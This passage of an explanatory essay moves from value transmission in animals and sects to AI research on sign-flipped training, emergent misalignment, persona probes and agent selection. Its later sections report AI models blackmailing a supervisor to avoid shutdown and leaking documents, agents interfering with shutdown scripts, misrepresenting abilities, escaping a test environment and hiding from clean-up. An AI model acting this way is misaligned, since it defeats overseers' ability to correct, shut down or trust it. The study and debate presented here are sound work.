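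It is uncertain how much infection harms rats. According to *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine*, infection also makes male rats more attractive to females, which might make up for some of the losses to cats. This could also help the parasite, which can spread through mating.

### Celibates and their recruits

People can also acquire a value from someone other than their parents, and a value that spreads this way can last even if it leaves its holders with no descendants. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose founders came from England to America in 1774, required all members to be celibate. They grew to several thousand members in the nineteenth century by converting adults and taking in children, many of whom left when they grew up. Recruitment later dwindled, and by the 2020s only a handful remained, in Maine.

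The Price equation separates the two processes. Suppose 1% of a population is celibate and everyone else has the same number of children. Selection reduces the celibate share from 1% to zero in a generation, so the selection term is −0.01. If one child in a hundred later adopts celibacy, the transmission term is +0.01 and the share stays at 1%. Selection against celibacy is as strong as possible in every generation, but recruitment offsets it.

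Such a community has to keep recruiting, though. If it has 4,000 members and loses 4% of them each year to death and departure, it needs 160 new ones a year to maintain its size. Those recruits must come from parents who were not celibate when they had children. If everyone had become a Shaker, the supply of recruits would soon have run out.

The history of a single sect can show that a value lasted for generations without biological inheritance, but not which of the sect's features kept the sect going. The Shakers required celibacy but also offered work, company and a home, and recruits may have come for these benefits and accepted celibacy as a condition.

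### Small families

A preference for small families is easier to maintain, because people who hold it usually have some children. Others can also copy it from neighbours, colleagues or television without joining a group. In South Korea, the average number of children per woman fell from about six in 1960 to about 0.7 in 2023. Genetic change can't explain such a rapid fall, and selection on genes would have favoured people who had more children.

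The fall alone does not show that people copied a preference. Contraception, longer schooling, expensive housing and better child survival could all reduce family size, even if people wanted as many children as before. To measure the effect of imitation, researchers would need to compare people for whom these factors were similar but who saw different family sizes around them.

If people tend to have about as many children as their parents did, selection might eventually reverse the decline in birth rates. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that it would. The United Nations had assumed in its forecasts that birth rates in countries where they had already fallen would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with a model in which people partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In the model, children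 from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so birth rates rise, and Collins and Page projected a larger world population than the United Nations did.

Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 that such inheritance is not enough to guarantee long-term growth. People with large families must also have enough children who have large families themselves.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a population starts at 100, 10% of couples have three children each, the other 90% have an average of 1.4, and all children survive and form couples of their own. In one version, all children follow their parents' example. In the other, half the children from large families switch to small ones, and nobody switches the other way.

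| Generations later | All children follow their parents | Half the children from large families switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 78 |
| 3 | 65 | 47 |
| 6 | 124 | 21 |

In the first version, the population shrinks by about a third and then recovers as large families become more common. In the second, it keeps shrinking. Three children per couple is 1.5 per parent, so the large-family group grows only if more than two thirds of its children stay in it (1.5 × 2/3 = 1).

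Studies can measure how similar parents' and children's family sizes are today, but not how often children will follow their parents' example a century from now, when schools, religions and the cost of raising a child may all have changed. There is some reason to doubt that the similarity will last, since most people who have small families today are descended from people who had large ones. But the Amish in North America have large families and keep most of their children in the community, and their numbers have grown quickly.

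In the second version of the example, the share of the population with the small-family preference settles at about 94%, because people from large families keep adopting it. But the population eventually shrinks by a quarter in every generation.

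## What happens when language models are trained toward opposite values

Moving one receptor to a different neuron made worms avoid a smell they normally like. In 2019, misplaced minus signs in a computer program had a similar effect on a language model at OpenAI.

### A sign error at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. People read four continuations of each passage and picked the happiest. A second model learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, r. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores.

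Training on a score alone tends to produce text that scores well but makes no sense. In one such test, GPT-2 wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the way GPT-2 originally wrote. The full reward for continuing passage x with text y was

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ is the probability that the original model writes y, π is the probability that the model in training writes y, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

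In a training run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug flipped the sign of GPT-2's reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for diverging from the original model. GPT-2 therefore learned to write fluent text with the lowest possible scores. Raters had been instructed to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing innocent passages.

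The two flips make sense if the first applied to the whole of R. Negating R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards both low scores and unnatural text. Flipping the penalty's sign back gives −r − β log(π/ρ), which still rewards low scores but penalises unnatural text.

For example, suppose β is 0.5 and the original model writes four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Share of original output | Score r |
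|---|---|---|
| Happy | 10% | 3 |
| Neutral | 89% | 0 |
| Explicit | 1% | −3 |
| Gibberish | One in a billion | 0 |

Under the intended reward, the best possible model writes each text with probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). This multiplies the weight of happy text by e⁶, or about 403, raising its share from 10% to about 98%. With the bug, the weight of explicit text is multiplied by 403 instead, raising its share from 1% to about 82%. Gibberish stays negligible in both cases.

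If the bug had only negated R as a whole, the best policy would have been to write only gibberish. That would earn 0.5 × log(1,000,000,000), or about 10.4, while writing only explicit text would earn 3 + 0.5 × log(100), or about 5.3.

Negating the whole training objective would thus have produced a useless model. The offensive model came from reversing one part of the objective and keeping the rest. Similarly, in the effort game, selection could favour spite towards a partner but never a wish to lower one's own payoff.

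The researchers noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

The accident shows that training can push a model towards reversed scores as effectively as towards the intended ones. It doesn't show whether reversed habits would survive further training as well as ordinary ones.

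### The pull of earlier training

In pretraining, today's language models learn to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, so that they follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, and misaligned if it doesn't.

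Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They use "inverse alignment" to mean bringing an aligned model close to its earlier state by training it on a small amount of data. Despite the name, this does not give the model the opposite values, since a model fresh from pretraining will continue a kind letter as readily as a cruel one.

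In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained these copies either forward, on answers written by a later copy, or back, on answers written by an earlier one. Going back produced a lower training loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. In one comparison using Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward.

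Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. A lower loss may also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, which are easier for any model to learn.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was rapid at first and then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the rapid phase as a return to the pretrained state, and the slower phase as resistance to leaving it. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

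Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as the stiffer springs, which stretch less. Training a model on new data changes its fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there was 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation relies on a specific assumption about how the data are distributed, which they name as its main limitation.

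On this theory, training favours whichever values came with the most data. A model fine-tuned to be cruel should drift back towards its pretraining, just as one fine-tuned to be kind does. If a society with inverted values pretrained a model on its own libraries, the model should tend to return to those values after being fine-tuned away from them.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied which fine-tuning examples most damage a model's alignment. They fine-tuned aligned models on sets of 3,000 harmless examples. One set had the largest gradients, which push hardest on the model's parameters, another had more typical examples, and a third was chosen at random. Before fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time. They succeeded 18.4% of the time after fine-tuning on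 the large-gradient examples, 12.7% after the random ones and 5.8% after the typical ones.

Many of the damaging examples were questions with short answers, which clashed with the model's wordy style. So a model can lose some of its alignment without training on anything harmful.

The evidence that these examples pull a model back to its pretraining is weaker. The large-gradient examples left Qwen's output barely closer to the pretrained model's than random examples did (a divergence of 0.14 against 0.15). Their gradients pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained model than those of typical examples, but only in the final layers, and the correlations were modest.

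### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that don't obviously follow from the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws and found that it also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

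According to Nature Asia, OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80% of the time afterward. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to about 20%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the insecure code was nearly identical whether or not it was presented as teaching material. The apparent intention differed, since a teacher has a good reason to show students a security flaw, while a programmer has no good reason to slip one into a customer's software.

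Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Broad changes needn't be harmful. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training on an outdated classification of birds unexpectedly changed the identity a model adopted.

The same paper reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that broad generalisation is the easier solution for a model to learn. This is plausible, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for narrower solutions. They found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

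If Soligo and colleagues are right, training makes it hard to reverse one judgement by itself. The altered worms, by contrast, kept most of their other preferences. This tendency in training mainly works against mixtures of ordinary and inverted values. It need not favour ordinary values over inverted ones, because being helpful everywhere should also be easier to learn than being helpful with one exception.

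The broad solution may be easy partly because the model already contains it. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of characters, from heroes to villains, and it can adopt any of them. Researchers call these characters personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The pattern existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of data made use of it. Removing the pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

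### Doubts about the evil persona

Emergent misalignment is less general than early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier.

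*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that the measured rates also shift substantially when a different judge, or the same judge with a different threshold, scores the same answers.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, came close to directly testing whether training favours good behaviour over bad. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Good behaviour at first seemed to have a large advantage, because just 40 safe examples undid most of the misalignment and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

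But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. They tested only one model, but their result shows how easily a difference in the data can look like an advantage for one set of values.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 questions was from the fine-tuning data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The further away a question was, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Misalignment also depended on format, falling by an average of 52.5% when they rewrote bad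 medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models that they had told to be evil. Harm tended to decrease with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models (average correlation −0.75), but was almost unrelated to distance in the models told to be evil (−0.08). The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona.

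However, the correlation for models told to be evil varied widely around the second average, from −0.66 to +0.69. The model with −0.66 had almost the same correlation (−0.65) after fine-tuning.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction in its activations that they associated with misalignment reduced this to 1.3%. When they instead removed the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. A model may contain several unpleasant personas, and different data may bring out different ones.

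These models are therefore poor examples of −U. An agent with the negation of its developers' goals would pursue the negated goals on every topic, at least when it thought it could succeed. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions, and in the models that Li and colleagues tested, the harm decreased with distance from the training data. The reason narrow data has such broad effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026).

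### What models read about AI

If models can adopt characters from their pretraining data, the way AI systems behave in that data may matter. It includes science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI could go wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four versions of a model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary data plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

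The researchers then described difficult situations and asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the second set. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

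| Pretraining data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two kinds of document had very unequal effects. On the first set, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI picked the misaligned action about half the time, as a model choosing at random would. The model trained on good examples picked it 9% of the time, so a model with exactly the opposite tendency would have picked it 91% of the time.

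This is some evidence that pretraining on human text favours one side. People mostly write about honesty and kindness as good things, and the rest of the data may have reinforced the good examples and worked against the bad ones. But the aligned action may have sounded more like a correct answer, which would have helped the good examples whatever the models had learned about AI. We can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

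All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The effect of pretraining therefore lasted through fine-tuning, as Ji and colleagues would expect.

But the model with bad examples also ended up better than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Other ways of adding such documents, however, led to a lasting increase in misalignment.

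### One preference direction for opposite characters

A model may behave well in training while keeping other goals, because training scores only what the model does, so researchers also study what happens inside it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the place where a model represents how much it likes a task, and asked whether characters with opposite tastes share it. They built a detector, called a linear probe, in four steps:

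1. They offered the model pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do.
2. From these choices, they calculated a utility μ for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model prefers that task to others.
3. They recorded the model's activations, x, when it had finished reading each task.
4. They fitted the formula μ̂ = w·x + b, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the utility.

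The weights w define a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the predicted utility. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the predicted utilities for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities calculated from the model's choices.

Gilg and colleagues trained this probe on Gemma's default character, a helpful assistant. They then told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds helpful tasks disgusting. For each task in 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, they gave the model a reply that carried out the task and read the probe at the end. They repeated this with a comparison probe, which used another model's representation of the text.

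| Character | Harmful minus harmless, Gemma probe | Harmful minus harmless, comparison probe |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Damien Kross | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The Gemma probe scored harmful tasks lower when the model was the assistant and higher when it was Kross. The comparison probe still scored them lower when the model was Kross, which suggests the wording of the conversation does not fully explain the reversal.

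The gap reversed for Kross, but it was only a quarter as large as the assistant's. In a similar test with true and false statements, the two gaps were nearly equal. The probe separated true from false statements by 1.9 standard deviations for the default assistant, and by 1.84 in the opposite direction when the model played a compulsive liar.

Across the wider set of tasks, Kross's own utilities had a correlation of r = −0.146 with the assistant's. An exact negation would have given −1, so Kross has inverted values only in the loose sense. If the probe had only detected what the assistant would like, its predictions should have had a similar negative correlation with Kross's utilities. Instead, the correlation was +0.243. The difference is real, but the predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in what Kross prefers.

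Gilg and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding w to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracting it from those for the other. Across six characters, including Kross, this moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. They could even get Kross to choose harmless tasks.

In open-ended conversation, pushing the activations along w made Kross more evil but did not make the assistant measurably more evil. The direction therefore seems to represent something like "I prefer this", while the character determines what the model prefers. Something similar may have happened in the mice whose fear of a place turned into attraction.

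If characters with opposite values share a mechanism for choosing, a model doesn't need a second mechanism to adopt inverted values. Gilg and colleagues don't take their results to show that models feel anything. Some theories hold that a creature must represent things as good or bad to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, but that such representations are not enough.

The results were much weaker in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The evil character narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks but did not reverse it, and adding w did not control the model's choices in the same way. Even in Gemma, the clear reversal for harmful tasks appeared only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the reply, not at the end of the user's request.

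Probes also largely failed to transfer between characters when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of describing the character in a prompt. The assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's with a correlation of +0.05. Each probe worked well on its own character, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. Fine-tuning may have given the sadist a partly separate way of representing what it prefers.

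This may not be true of fine-tuning in general. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model did partly carry over to fine-tuned characters, including one that hid malice in seemingly helpful advice.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the model's activations along a direction for honesty that they had found in the original model, which reduced the share to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The honesty direction still worked after fine-tuning, though more than half of the misalignment remained.

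Developers who use probes to watch for bad behaviour have to account for the model changing character. If they train a probe on the default assistant to recognise what the model regards as good, the probe may give a harmful task a high score when the model is playing a character like Kross.

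## Experiments with AI agents under competition and under opposed goals

Fine-tuning changes one model at a time, but people who run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) also choose between them. When they drop the agents that lose money and copy those that make money, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. Researchers have begun to study such selection in small simulated markets. Other researchers have given a single agent a goal that conflicts with its employer's, or warned it that it was about to be shut down, and recorded what it did.

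### A market that bred wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The rest of the payment rule depended on the market:

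- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500, and agents could write as much as they liked for free.
- In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

Agents went bankrupt when their balance fell below zero. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude rewrote the prompts, with instructions to vary the text and no information about the market. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't work out what earned money and adjust to it.

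The researchers ran each market ten times for 25 rounds, along with a version without selection. These are the averages in the first and last rounds:

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the accuracy market, an agent that is right with probability a earns 100 − 500(1 − a) per round on average, so it makes money only if it is right more than 80% of the time. The first agents lost about 215 a round, enough to bankrupt a typical one in the fifth round. The first agents in the token market lost about as much, and the last ones, at 160 tokens, were still losing 60 a round.

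The token market never penalised right answers, yet accuracy collapsed. Claude usually needs to write out the steps of a long multiplication to get it right, and the steps use tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money by suppressing the working, and the errors followed. Lande's equation, which links a trait's evolution to its effect on fitness, has a version for two traits. It gives the change in average accuracy as

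Δā = G_aa β_a + G_at β_t

Here β_a and β_t are the strength of selection on accuracy and on token use, G_aa is the heritable variation in accuracy, and G_at measures how much accuracy and token use vary together. In the token market, selection does not act directly on accuracy (β_a = 0), but it favours agents that use fewer tokens (β_t < 0), and those agents tend to be less accurate (G_at > 0), so accuracy falls.

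The version without selection shows what the rewriting does by itself. The researchers removed two agents at random in each round and copied randomly chosen survivors, so the selection term of the Price equation was zero on average, leaving only the transmission term. Accuracy rose to 67%. This was not statistically significant with ten runs, but Claude may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If so, selection in the token market lowered accuracy even though rewriting tended to raise it, and about half of the improvement in the accuracy market may have come from rewriting.

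Changing the payment rule reversed the direction of selection, much as changing the sign of k did in the effort game. But it would not have reversed selection on the agents' goals. Suppose one agent wanted its answers to be right and another wanted its answers to be wrong. In the accuracy market, the agent that wanted wrong answers would lose 400 a round and go bankrupt in the third round, so selection would remove its goal. In the token market, the two agents would earn the same amount if they wrote equally little, so selection would favour neither goal.

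Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and their markets were deliberately crude. Customers who checked the answers would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result matters more for work that customers can't easily check, since tokens cost money in most real AI systems.

### Selfish assistants in large groups

Selection can also work through imitation, when people copy whoever seems to be doing well. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games for them. Each user had one of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. The researchers had asked each model to write hundreds of strategies for each attitude and turn them into short programs, which played the games.

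In the public goods game, players decide in each of 20 rounds whether to contribute 1 unit, which the game doubles and shares equally among all players. A contributor gets back 0.5 of that unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, a disaster happens unless at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it.

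After each generation, every user compared scores with one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much better the other user did, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who met someone equally successful copied them half the time, and one who met someone with the best possible score while having the worst copied them 73% of the time. This is a gentle kind of selection, but it went on for 2,000 generations. The table shows the share of users with the collective attitude at the end, and how much of the possible group payoff they achieved.

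| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably protect the collective attitude because some of them contain no selfish members. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective by chance, and their members will do well enough for others to copy them. In groups of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion. As with Lewontin's mould, selection between groups can oppose selection within them, but only if the groups differ. The exact shares changed when Willis and colleagues altered the strength of selection, but poor outcomes were still more likely in large groups.

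If the collective goal is the highest total payoff for the group, its negation is the lowest total, which is a malicious goal rather than a selfish one. In the public goods game, every contribution raises the total by 1, so a malicious agent would never contribute. It would play exactly like a thoroughly selfish agent, and imitators looking for high scores would copy both equally. In large groups, selection in this game should therefore favour the malicious goal over the collective one. The two agents could behave differently in the collective risk game, where the total is lowest when contributors fall just one short of the number needed. The malicious agent would sometimes contribute to an effort that it expected to fail, and would earn less than the selfish agent as a result.

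The results also depend on which model the agents run on. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could donate to each other and the more successful half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version without selection, so some of the change may have come from how the models rewrote the advice.

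### Will selection give AI systems a wish to survive?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power, because such agents will be better at persisting. He uses "selfish" very broadly. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, an AI that puts people out of work has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is. Pilgrim and colleagues think their token-saving agents resemble selfish ones in this sense, since they limit their own token use and give useless answers. But an AI can be selfish in this sense whatever it values, so an agent that makes mistakes because it skips its working doesn't necessarily want to survive.

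Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, which dog breeding also meets, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce. A competitive market can work the same way. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

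The agents in the token market were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, because people controlled which ones reproduced. Yet the agents still acquired a trait that nobody had selected for. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this happens, and mention breeders whose potatoes turned poisonous. Their argument is therefore strongest when selecting for the traits people want doesn't also produce dangerous ones.

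In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without such control, and they say this reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They think breeding may also become dangerous because of what people select for. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that AI developers select for intelligence, which may help AI escape, whereas farmers select for traits that don't help animals escape.

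They also warn that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 unwanted copies of an agent are running on other people's computers, and 10 of them are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders. About 10 ordinary copies and 5 good hiders remain, so the share of good hiders has risen from 1% to a third. If the survivors multiply and pass on their ability to hide, the next clean-up will be harder. Removing every copy the first time would prevent this.

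Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people have bred stronger chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control. This comparison is weak, since a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with an internet connection can do much more. He has a better reply to Müller and colleagues, who worry that hobbyists, platforms and criminals will select for traits that the original developers avoided. Boudry points out that these users are still breeders, and that their different tastes make it less likely that every AI will end up with the same selfish character. He also expects any AI that did escape to face a long contest with defenders, as computer viruses have.

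Boudry published a shorter version of this essay in PNAS in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour and may miss rare but disastrous failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 tasks, for example, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could allow evolution to begin.

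In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. False eyes on wings spread among moths because they fool predators, but fooling anyone has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. He says models have no wishes beyond what people programmed and sit idle until someone asks them for something.

He is right that today's models did not inherit their deception from generations of successful deceivers. But people could easily create a market that rewards deception. If customers keep the agent that persuades them and its owner copies its prompt, the number of copies depends on whom the agent fools. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions, began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Those agents changed themselves, so this was not selection in a population, but selection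 could favour the same behaviour.

An agent can also do something alarming while pursuing only its task. One of Boudry's readers cites an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Both sides think blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, and both would ban the release of agents that copy themselves, but they disagree about how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measuring how far a system has acquired the ingredients of evolution, since regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until they can tell which one they are looking at.

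Even blind selection would not necessarily favour a goal U over its opposite, −U. Some escaped agents might copy themselves in order to increase the number of paperclips in the world, and others in order to reduce it. Both could spread, as long as making and destroying paperclips took equal effort. Selection would remove agents that disliked being copied or wanted to be found, whatever their goal for paperclips.

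### Blackmail with and without a threat

An agent may resist shutdown to protect its goal even if it has never undergone selection. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested this with Anthropic in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave models harmless jobs at invented companies and access to email. In the best-known scenario, recounted in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude 4 learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

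Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. Models often resorted to blackmail when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96% of runs. To study the conflict by itself, the researchers removed the threat of replacement and gave the models a chance to leak confidential documents to an outsider who shared their goal. Many models leaked them. When there was neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, the models almost never did anything harmful.

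Another condition kept the threat but removed the conflict, because the replacement model would pursue the same goal. Most models still resorted to blackmail, though slightly less often. Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain this. An agent that cares only about its goal should accept being replaced by a successor that will pursue that goal at least as well, just as Bostrom's self-copying program could accept losing one copy. Perhaps these models gave some weight to their own continuation. They may also have misjudged the situation, or written what a character in such a story would do.

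Boudry prefers the last explanation. He quotes the AI researcher Séb Krier, who says that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will declare its love in a romance. One of Lynch and colleagues' results counts against the simplest form of this view. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it called tests. However, a model that suspects a test may behave well to pass, and what it says about its beliefs may not be accurate. A model could also believe a situation is real and still respond in a way it learned from human stories.

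### Shutting down in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simpler test. They asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway, for example by interfering with the script.

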